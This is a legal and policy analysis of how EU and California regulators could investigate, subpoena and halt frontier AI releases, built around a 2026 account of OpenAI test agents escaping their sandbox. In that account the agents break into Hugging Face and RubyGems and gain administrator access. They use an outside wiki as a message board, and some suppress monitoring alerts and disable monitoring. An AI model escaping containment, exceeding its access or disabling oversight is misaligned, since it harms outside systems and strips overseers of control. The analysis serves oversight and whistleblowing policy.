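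In the EU, companies have another argument for refusing to answer, because it is unsettled how far the AI Act applies before a model's release. A provider fined for refusing could take that question to the EU's courts, and the AI Office might have to win the case before it could rely on Article 91 to request information about models in internal use.

### Logs that nobody kept

Even with a subpoena, regulators cannot obtain records that no longer exist. AI agents generate enormous logs, and companies routinely delete old data to save storage. If a system deleted its logs after 30 days, the records from late May and 27 June would have been gone before the states asked OpenAI to preserve them in early August, and those from the agents' escape on 8 July would have been at most days from deletion. OpenAI's own chronology starts in May, so it did keep some earlier records, but outsiders cannot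 tell how much it lost.

Alabama's subpoena orders OpenAI to describe any relevant document that no longer exists, including who destroyed it, when and why. This description is useful only if the company knows what the document contained. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but the requirement does not cover raw test logs.

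The surviving logs may also be unreliable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems. An intruder with that access can often change or delete records, so an examiner would need to compare the logs with copies stored elsewhere. Monitoring records may be incomplete too. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If a company saved only the AI monitor's alerts, officials could not check what the monitor missed.

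Engineers who run AI systems know where the logs are and when they will be deleted. If one of them reports within days of an incident, an agency can send the company a preservation demand that names the system and the dates before deciding whether to investigate.

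## Legal powers to halt or delay a deployment

Once officials can prove that a model is dangerous, they need a legal power to keep the company from releasing it. A nuclear regulator can suspend a plant's licence, but neither the EU nor California requires a licence to release a frontier model, so a release goes ahead unless officials intervene. The European Commission can block a release itself, through the AI Office, but California's attorney general has to persuade a judge to do so.

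### Article 93 of the AI Act

Only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). National authorities can act under other laws. Italy's data protection authority, for example, has used privacy law to block chatbots.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

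- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most advanced models. If a developer neglects those duties, the Commission can fine it, ask it to restrict the model, or evaluate the model and then ask the developer to reduce the risks.

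The only stated condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would probably argue that the Commission needs at least as much proof for these measures as for requiring risk reduction, because they cost the company more. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would be wise to evaluate the model first if it has time.

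Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, and recall gets back what customers already have. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, both mean switching off access. If the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot retrieve downloaded copies, so an order issued after release may achieve very little.

Although Article 93 is worded in terms of requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover also applies here, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to press reports based on investors' information. A full year at that rate would make the ceiling about $800 million, or eleven days' revenue. A company might decide that an early release was worth the fine, but it would then be defying the regulator of a very large market.

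Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could be the fastest way to delay a release if the company wants to cooperate.

### Hearings, appeals and urgent orders

Providers normally have a right to be heard before the Commission acts against them. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which covers ordinary products. Under that article, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. The authority can act first and hear the company afterwards if health or safety makes the matter urgent.

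A fine takes longer because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes, and the provider can ask for more time and for access to the Commission's file.

That access could worry an insider, because a few named outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can generally read the documents on the file without redactions. They are not allowed to pass the contents to the company. The regulation also treats people who volunteered documents as having agreed to this access. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. The AI Office promises to ask whistleblowers for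 consent before sharing details that identify them, but the regulation does not explain how that promise fits with these rules.

A company that loses can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months and ten days. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, so a valid order to hold back a model would usually last through the appeal.

The same regulation contains a faster power, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The Commission must also find a prima facie infringement,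 meaning that enough evidence suggests, before a full investigation, that the provider broke the act.

This is probably the most useful power in either jurisdiction for an insider with documents. The Commission would not have to finish an evaluation before using it. A model that gives expert-level help with a virus may not break any specific prohibition, but Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An internal test result and a plan to release the model without adequate safeguards could be enough for a prima facie finding.

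However, a court might strike down this power. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that the power to keep a product off the market is new and that only the EU's legislators could have created it. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency. No court has ruled on this.

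### Models still in internal use

In October 2026 the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic set off an argument about whether the AI Act applies to models under test. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the cases raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape a test environment. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers say the act does not cover testing because of its research exemption.

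These lawyers can point to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. A recital adds that providers' duties should apply once a model is on the market, but not to a provider's own model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The definition of making a model available, quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, also requires that the company supply it "for distribution or use on the Union market". On this reading, the act did not cover the research model in the Hugging Face attack, regardless of where its agents went.

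The wider reading relies on other parts of the text. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, although the definition excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are put on the market. Under another recital, providers should evaluate models with systemic risk before first putting them on the market and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that life begins with the first large training run, and later versions that the same company builds from that run count as the same model. A developer might therefore have duties over an unreleased version of a model it already sells.

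Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has treated the act as covering at least some testing. Constantin reports that she told the act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests for information covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. But a request is much easier to justify than an order, because the Commission can ask for facts to find out whether the act applies.

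The agents' escape into the real world may not help the Commission much. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside one.

The wider reading seems persuasive for a model that the company plans to sell in Europe, since the act could hardly require an evaluation before release if duties began only after release. The narrow reading is stronger for a model built only for research. Even if the wider reading prevailed for such a model, most of Article 93 would be useless because there would be no product on the market to withdraw. The Commission could still ask the company to reduce risks, perhaps by isolating the test computers more tightly, but only after an evaluation had shown a systemic risk at EU level.

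### Penalties under SB 53

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Its safety framework must explain how the company weighs its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not set a level of risk above which the company must decide against either. A company could find a serious danger, describe it accurately, follow its framework and still release the model.

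Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of these duties under SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the second quarter, OpenAI took in that much about every twenty minutes. The law lets a court issue an injunction to protect a covered employee from retaliation, but its enforcement section doesn't provide for one to stop a model.

California's Unfair Competition Law may partly fill the gap. It allows the attorney general to treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice and to ask a court to forbid it. If a company was about to sell a model without a safeguard that its framework promised for models with a certain ability, the attorney general could ask a judge to hold the company to that promise. The company might argue that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy for breaches of SB 53, but courts have generally allowed the Unfair Competition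 Law to add to other remedies unless a statute expressly rules this out.

Such a case would depend on how the company worded its framework. A promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" would give a judge almost nothing to enforce. Enforcing companies' own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, since SB 53 lets them revise a framework if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

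### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November in San Francisco, concerns how OpenAI trains and tests its models. If he wins, the order could therefore cover models in internal use, where the Commission's powers are weakest.

California Attorney General Bonta's complaint cites two laws on its cover page. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The other is the state's law on public nuisance, a condition that harms the health, safety or comfort of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Earlier nuisance cases have concerned hazards such as polluted water and lead paint. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who uses an internet-connected computer,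 and that the public should not have to pay for protection against the company's experiments.

When SB 53 passed, Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* anticipated that Bonta's office would enforce the state's AI laws. The cover page of the suit against OpenAI, the most prominent AI safety case Bonta's office has brought, lists two much older laws and not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still form part of the unfair competition claim. Bonta writes that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would break SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. But neither Boone's account of the suit nor Lecher's (2026), *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, mentions SB 53.

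The older laws may suit the facts better, since the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nuisance law does not require 50 possible deaths, and conduct can be a nuisance even if no statute forbids it. Nuisance may therefore be California's best claim against a danger that is lawful under SB 53.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and, according to Boone, give up any profits from the practices Bonta calls risky. The complaint's title also includes a request for abatement, which means removing the nuisance. News coverage of the suit doesn't mention a request for a preliminary injunction, which could bind the company before trial, or any court ruling.

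The changes OpenAI has made to its practices since July could become an important defence. In August it described more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and more spending on monitoring. California courts issue injunctions to prevent future harm, so a company that has already fixed the problem can argue that there is nothing left to forbid. Bonta argues that the problem continues, citing OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

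His complaint also quotes a warning by current and former employees about a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. A court has therefore already received a warning from insiders, though through a public statement and four months after the attack.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a California judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how much harm the plaintiff would suffer without the order, compared with the harm the order would do to the defendant. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but the plaintiff must have some chance of winning.

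The California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) makes it easier for public officials to get an injunction before trial when the law they are enforcing specifically provides for injunctions. If the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the two harms directly. The Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions, so Attorney General Rob Bonta's office could rely on this rule.

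In a 1986 case, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner expressed a similar test as a formula. California judges do not calculate in this way, but the formula shows why a future danger is hard to stop. Let *P* be the chance that the state wins at trial, *q* the chance that the model causes a disaster before the trial, *D* the damage from that disaster and *C* the cost to the company of a delay. The judge should grant the order if:

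*P* × *q* × *D* > (1 − *P*) × *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disaster would cost $100 billion and the delay $2 billion. If the state has an even chance of winning its case, the order makes sense when the chance of disaster is above 2%. That threshold rises to 6% if the state has a 25% chance of winning, and falls to 0.5% if it has an 80% chance. A clear law would improve the state's chance of winning and so let a judge act on a much less certain danger.

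Suppose the San Francisco engineer's company is three weeks from releasing its model that gave expert-level help with a dangerous virus. As far as the engineer knows, the company has followed its framework and told no lies. The attorney general would therefore have to rely on the "unfair" part of the Unfair Competition Law or on public nuisance. Both are vague, and a judge may hesitate to apply them to software that has not yet hurt anyone.

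Her evidence would help most in showing what the company knew. In *People v. ConAgra*, a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against manufacturers that had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. A dated test result and the managers' replies could similarly show that the company knew its model was dangerous.

An anonymous message would not be enough, because judges decide these motions mostly on sworn statements and documents. The engineer could sign a statement and give up her anonymity, or the attorney general could subpoena the test result and ask an independent biologist to explain it. The company would bring its own expert, who might testify that filters in the released product block such questions. The judge would then need to know how well the filters work, and the original test could not show that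 because it was run without them.

A judge might be more willing to grant a narrow order, such as one postponing the release for 30 days while an independent examiner tests the filters. This would cost the company much less than an indefinite ban. That lowers *C* in the formula, so a smaller risk would justify the order.

The wording of an injunction also affects whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal usually suspends an injunction that requires a party to do something new, but not one that prohibits an action. An order not to release the model would generally stay in force, while an order to install better monitoring might be suspended for a year or more.

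The Federal Trade Commission can make a similar request to a federal court if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking consumer protection law. It faces the same difficulty with the engineer's report, because a dangerous ability is not in itself a deceptive or unfair practice.

### Two deployment bans that never took effect

Legislators in California and New York have each passed a bill that would have given officials a clearer legal claim for halting a deployment. California's Senate Bill 1047, the first of the two, would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in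 risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The next year, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which has no such ban.

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow the model of SB 53. The version that takes effect in January 2027 does not contain the ban.

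| | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Outside the ban | Training and reasonable evaluation | Training, development and evaluation | Not applicable |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training; 30% for later violations | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
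| Injunction for breach of safety duties | Yes | Yes | Not provided for |
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | Rewritten without the ban | In force since January 2026 |

Neither bill would have required developers to get permission before releasing a model. The company would have judged its own risk, and an attorney general who disagreed would have had to sue. The judge would still have had to weigh uncertain evidence, but the state would have been more likely to win because the law would have forbidden the release itself. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could also have sued over an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone was hurt.

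Critics of the bans had a fair objection to the word "unreasonable". There is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people, and a cautious developer could not have known in advance how much risk a court would accept. Supporters could answer that courts apply the same standard to dams, drugs and cars, and that a vague duty not to cause a catastrophe is better than no duty.

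The bans would not have covered the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because both bills exempted evaluation. SB 1047's other requirements might have mattered more. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely and protections against unsafe modifications.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed its own work at least twice in the months after the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gives two reasons: the attack and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities.

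OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had resumed some of the work, but its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, using about 20% as much computing as the activity it watched.

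The pause did not keep Astra from the public for long. Altman said in August that new models would still come out soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. That was less than four weeks after OpenAI announced that the model might cross its highest threshold. By then, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies.

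On 25 September OpenAI announced a second halt, this time to the training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report instead attributes the halt to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model had found a gap in the filter on the system that looks up internet addresses.

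OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. The company thus set its own condition for resuming and would decide when it had met that condition. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty House Democrats still described training, testing and tool use as paused on 29 October.

No official had publicly ordered either halt, but official pressure may have contributed. 15 states had asked OpenAI in August to stop its tests, and several investigations were under way by late September. The pressure didn't come from the White House, as President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

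SB 53 may still have required part of the slowdown. The April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. If the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53 contained the same commitment, and Astra met the threshold, continuing to train it without those safeguards would have broken the law. OpenAI described its evidence only as preliminary, and no one else had the test results. An employee who knew that Astra had clearly met the threshold could have reported a breach to the attorney general before the launch.

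## How long investigations take compared with model releases

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI warned that its Astra model might reach the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. If an employee had written to California's attorney general about Astra that day, his office would have had at most 24 days before the launch to sort and check the report, gather evidence and persuade a judge. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the same office took 71 days to serve the subpoena that it announced on 1 October.

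### From the attack to the lawsuit

The table lists the official responses to the attack alongside OpenAI's announcements, with days counted from 11 July, when the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Officials | OpenAI | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | | Discloses its models' part in the attack | 10 |
| 3 August | 15 states ask OpenAI to keep its records and stop certain tests | | 23 |
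| 18 August | | Warns that Astra may reach its "Critical" threshold | 38 |
| 24 August | Alabama serves a subpoena; the EU AI Office sends its first formal requests | | 44 |
| By 6 September | California opens an investigation | | 57 at most |
| By 11 September | | Launches GPT-6 Astra | 62 at most |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | Has by now cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | 81 |
| Mid-October | The FTC confirms that it has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | | About 95 |
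| 16 November | California sues | | 128 |

Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) gives the date of the states' letter. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported California's investigation on 6 September, so that is the latest date it could have begun.

The states' letter was quick, but OpenAI could have ignored it. Alabama made the first demand with legal force, six weeks after the attack. The AI Office sent its requests the same day. Its enforcement powers were then three weeks old, according to Mätzler, and that may explain the timing better than the Hugging Face incident does.

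These steps were unlikely to produce useful evidence about Astra before its launch. State investigators often give a company about a month to reply. Montana's attorney general, for example, gave Meta 30 days to answer a demand about its Muse AI app, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. If officials had asked OpenAI about Astra on 24 August and given it 30 days, the answer would have been due on 23 September, at least 12 days after the launch.

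OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story about ignored employee warnings at OpenAI. No official had publicly ordered the company to cancel the model.

An older investigation of OpenAI moved at about the same speed. OpenAI received the states' subpoena about ChatGPT on 12 June, according to Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). On 15 October, Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that eight attorneys general were suing for penalties and court-ordered safeguards. It is unclear whether the eight relied on documents from that subpoena. If they did, the investigation went from subpoena to lawsuits in about 125 days, while ChatGPT remained on the market.

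### The gap between releases

Between June 2025 and February 2026, the three largest American developers released eleven models that they presented as their best overall or their best for coding.

| Company | Releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) | 97, 29, 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February) | 55, 56, 73 |
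| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 June), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | 154, 93 |

The median gap between successive releases by the same company was about 65 days. At that pace, a company under investigation would release about two models in the 128 days California took to get from the attack to a lawsuit. A stricter list of models might leave out GPT-5.3-Codex and Sonnet 4.5, which would raise the median gap to about 95 days.

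Releases come faster for an agency that watches all three companies. From August onwards, the median gap between consecutive releases on the list, regardless of company, was 14 days.

The pace of releases does not seem to have slowed much since. By July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra.

Even when a company releases models two months apart, training and testing each one can take much longer, and insiders can see a problem early in that process. But an insider may learn of the worst test result only in the last few weeks, when the company runs its final evaluations.

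### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly alleged to California officials that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a state law that had been in effect for about five weeks. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released days earlier.

Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Failing to do so could breach SB 53.

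OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

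Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led world rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office may have made private enquiries. News coverage of Bonta's November lawsuit does not mention the allegation, and by then OpenAI had moved on to the GPT-6 models.

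The Midas Project, an outside group, built its complaint from published documents. An official could compare the framework with the safety report in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to establish how OpenAI's experts had decided that the model lacked autonomy, and whether any of them had disagreed. An employee who attended those discussions could have told the attorney general about them before the release. The Midas Project could complain only afterwards, because it needed the safety report that OpenAI published with the model.

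### Typical lengths of investigations

California's 128 days were fast by the standards of financial and technology regulators. In recent years, the SEC has taken about two years on average to go from opening an investigation to filing a case. At the median gap of 65 days between flagship models, a company would release about eleven of them in that time.

The SEC can move much faster when the evidence is public and the question is simple. On 7 August 2018, Elon Musk tweeted that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. The SEC sued him 51 days later, alleging that this was false. The statement was public, and investigators mainly had to find out what Musk had agreed with potential investors. When a report concerns an unreleased model, the statement, the test and the people who understand the test are usually all inside the company.

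The European Commission took almost two years to fine X, Musk's social network, under the Digital Services Act. It opened proceedings on 18 December 2023, sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. The decision covered X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission was still examining how X handled illegal content. Much of the evidence in the decision was visible on X's website, which should make such a case easier to investigate than one about a model's internal tests.

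These cases ended in penalties or lawsuits, and officials can take weaker steps sooner. Officials also had less reason to hurry, because a misleading badge on a social network does not put lives at risk. But an urgent AI case would face some of the same delays. The company has a right to see the allegations and reply, officials must read what it submits, and if they skip required steps, their decision may be overturned on appeal.

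### If the two employees had written to the attorney general

After the Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had ignored two employees' warnings, Marcus complained in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the company had caused chaos while "government does nothing to stop them". No public account shows that anyone in government had received the warnings. Suppose the employees had also written to the attorney general on the day they e-mailed the executives.

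The Times story dates the e-mails only to "months before" the attack. This example assumes they were sent on 1 April 2026, 101 days before the break-in. It also assumes that the office accepted the report, that SB 53 or another law protected both employees, and that officials had a legal claim they were willing to take to court.

The fast schedule allows one week for triage, two for a technical assessment and one for drafting a subpoena. OpenAI then gets 30 days to answer, as Meta did in Montana, and the office needs four more weeks to read the documents and write a complaint. The slow schedule uses the timing of the real investigation. Bonta's office opened that investigation six to seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, served the subpoena 71 days after the disclosure and sued 118 days after it. Both schedules end with the earliest ordinary hearing on a preliminary injunction,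 which normally requires 16 court days' notice in California.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Report arrives | 1 April | 1 April |
| Investigation opens | 22 April | Mid-May |
| Subpoena | 29 April | 11 June |
| Documents due | 29 May | 11 July |
| Lawsuit | 26 June | 28 July |
| Hearing on a preliminary injunction | 21 July | 19 August |

On the slow schedule, the office could have opened an investigation and served a subpoena before July. OpenAI's documents would have been due on the day the agents broke into Hugging Face.

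On the fast schedule, the office would also have received the documents and filed its lawsuit by the end of June, but the hearing would have come ten days after the break-in began. The office could have asked for a temporary restraining order, which a California judge can grant on about a day's notice. But it would have needed to show an immediate danger, and its evidence might have been too old to show that.

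OpenAI's technical report shows why. On 8 May an agent first tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the internal service meant to supply agents with software packages. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. If the subpoena covered only documents that existed when OpenAI received it on 29 April, its response would have included none of this. The judge would have seen two employees' worries about monitoring and the executives' reply that the tests had to move quickly. On 26 June, the day of this imaginary lawsuit, agents actually took control of Artifactory, and OpenAI received its first alert the next day.

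Both schedules are probably too optimistic. The real investigation concerned a famous attack. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Bonta calling it "a top priority" and "all hands on deck." A warning about poor monitoring, with no victim, would normally wait longer. The fast schedule also assumes OpenAI would send useful documents within 30 days. Bonta says the company had not done so when he sued, 47 days after the subpoena. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control.

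The result depends heavily on when the e-mails were sent. To get a hearing before the break-in, the employees would have had to report by about 20 March on the fast schedule or about 20 February on the slow one. Either date would fit the phrase "months before", and both fall after 1 January, when SB 53 began protecting covered employees.

The deadline may have been earlier than July. On 11 September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By the end of May, the attorney general's office would at best have just received OpenAI's documents.

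A member of the team that saw an agent reach the internet around 26 May would have had stronger evidence but less time. On the fast schedule, a report that day would have led to a subpoena on 23 June, with the documents due on 23 July, so only a faster kind of order could have stopped the attack.

If the employees had reported to the EU AI Office on 1 April, the Office could not have compelled anyone to answer for another four months. The Office promises to reply within three months, so the employees could have expected to hear by early July what it had done.

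A subpoena might have helped even without a court order. If OpenAI had known that the attorney general was investigating its monitoring, someone might have sent the security alert of 27 June to a lawyer or a senior manager, who might have stopped the run. This is speculation, but it is the most plausible way an April report could have prevented the attack on either schedule, and only the early steps would have had to be quick.

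### What would shorten the process

**Emergency powers** could cut the 25 days between the lawsuit and the hearing on the fast schedule to a few days. American aviation officials, for example, grounded most Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. European customers can also lose access to an AI model suddenly, and Cornelißen cites the US blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as an example.

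The European Commission already has an emergency power of this kind. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases". But an emergency order still requires evidence. Aviation officials could see a hole in the aircraft, while the attorney general's office in this example would have spent most of its time trying to find out what OpenAI's agents were doing.

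**Standing access** would shorten the middle of the process, the slowest part of the fast schedule. If officials could already search a developer's test logs and incident records, they would not need 37 days to draft a subpoena and wait for the answer. Officials could then sue on 20 May and have a hearing on 12 June, about a month before the break-in. By searching current logs, they would also have found the first attempts to reach the internet in early May, which an April subpoena would have missed.

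Access to a model is easier to arrange than access to logs. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Such tests can confirm a claim that a model is good at hacking, but they would not have confirmed the two employees' complaint, which was about how OpenAI monitored its models during tests. Companies could reasonably object to permanent access to their logs, because each new account gives thieves another way in and the logs may reveal research secrets.

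Prior knowledge of a company should help officials ask the right questions, and Bonta's office knew OpenAI better than most. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and signed a binding agreement with the company, which included security commitments and a committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", but it still took 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure to serve its subpoena. The office may have spent some of that time in voluntary talks with OpenAI, which would be a normal first step with a company it already knew.

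The 2025 agreement could help insiders more than it did in this case. An employee who knew that the committee had never reviewed a model could report a specific broken promise, and officials would know whom to question. Such a report is easier to investigate than a general complaint about weak monitoring.

**A duty to notify before release** would give officials time they do not have now. Under SB 53, a developer can publish the required report on a new model on the same day it releases the model. By contrast, American merger law requires companies planning a large merger to notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more information.

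Under a similar rule for frontier models, officials using the fast schedule could complete triage and technical assessment in three weeks, before the waiting period ended, but not the whole investigation. If an insider's report looked credible after those three weeks, they could extend the wait to keep the model off the market while they obtained the documents. The developer would then have more reason to answer quickly than it has now, because each week of delay would postpone its own product.

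The waiting period would burden every release, including the great majority that no insider complains about. A wait of 30 days is almost half the median gap between releases, though a developer could do its final testing during that time. Competitors not covered by the rule would not have to wait. A narrower rule could cover only models that reach a high-risk category in the developer's own framework, as GPT-5.3-Codex did, but developers would then have a reason to rate their models lower.

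A duty tied to release would not have covered the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face. To cover such a model, the duty would have to apply before the developer tests the model with its safeguards removed. Developers run such tests all the time, so an agency would soon receive more notices than it could read unless it limited them to the most capable models.

A duty to report incidents afterwards is easier to define, and the AI Act already has one. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said the company had filed a report. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. An insider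 who knows when managers first heard of an incident can tell the Commission whether the report was late.

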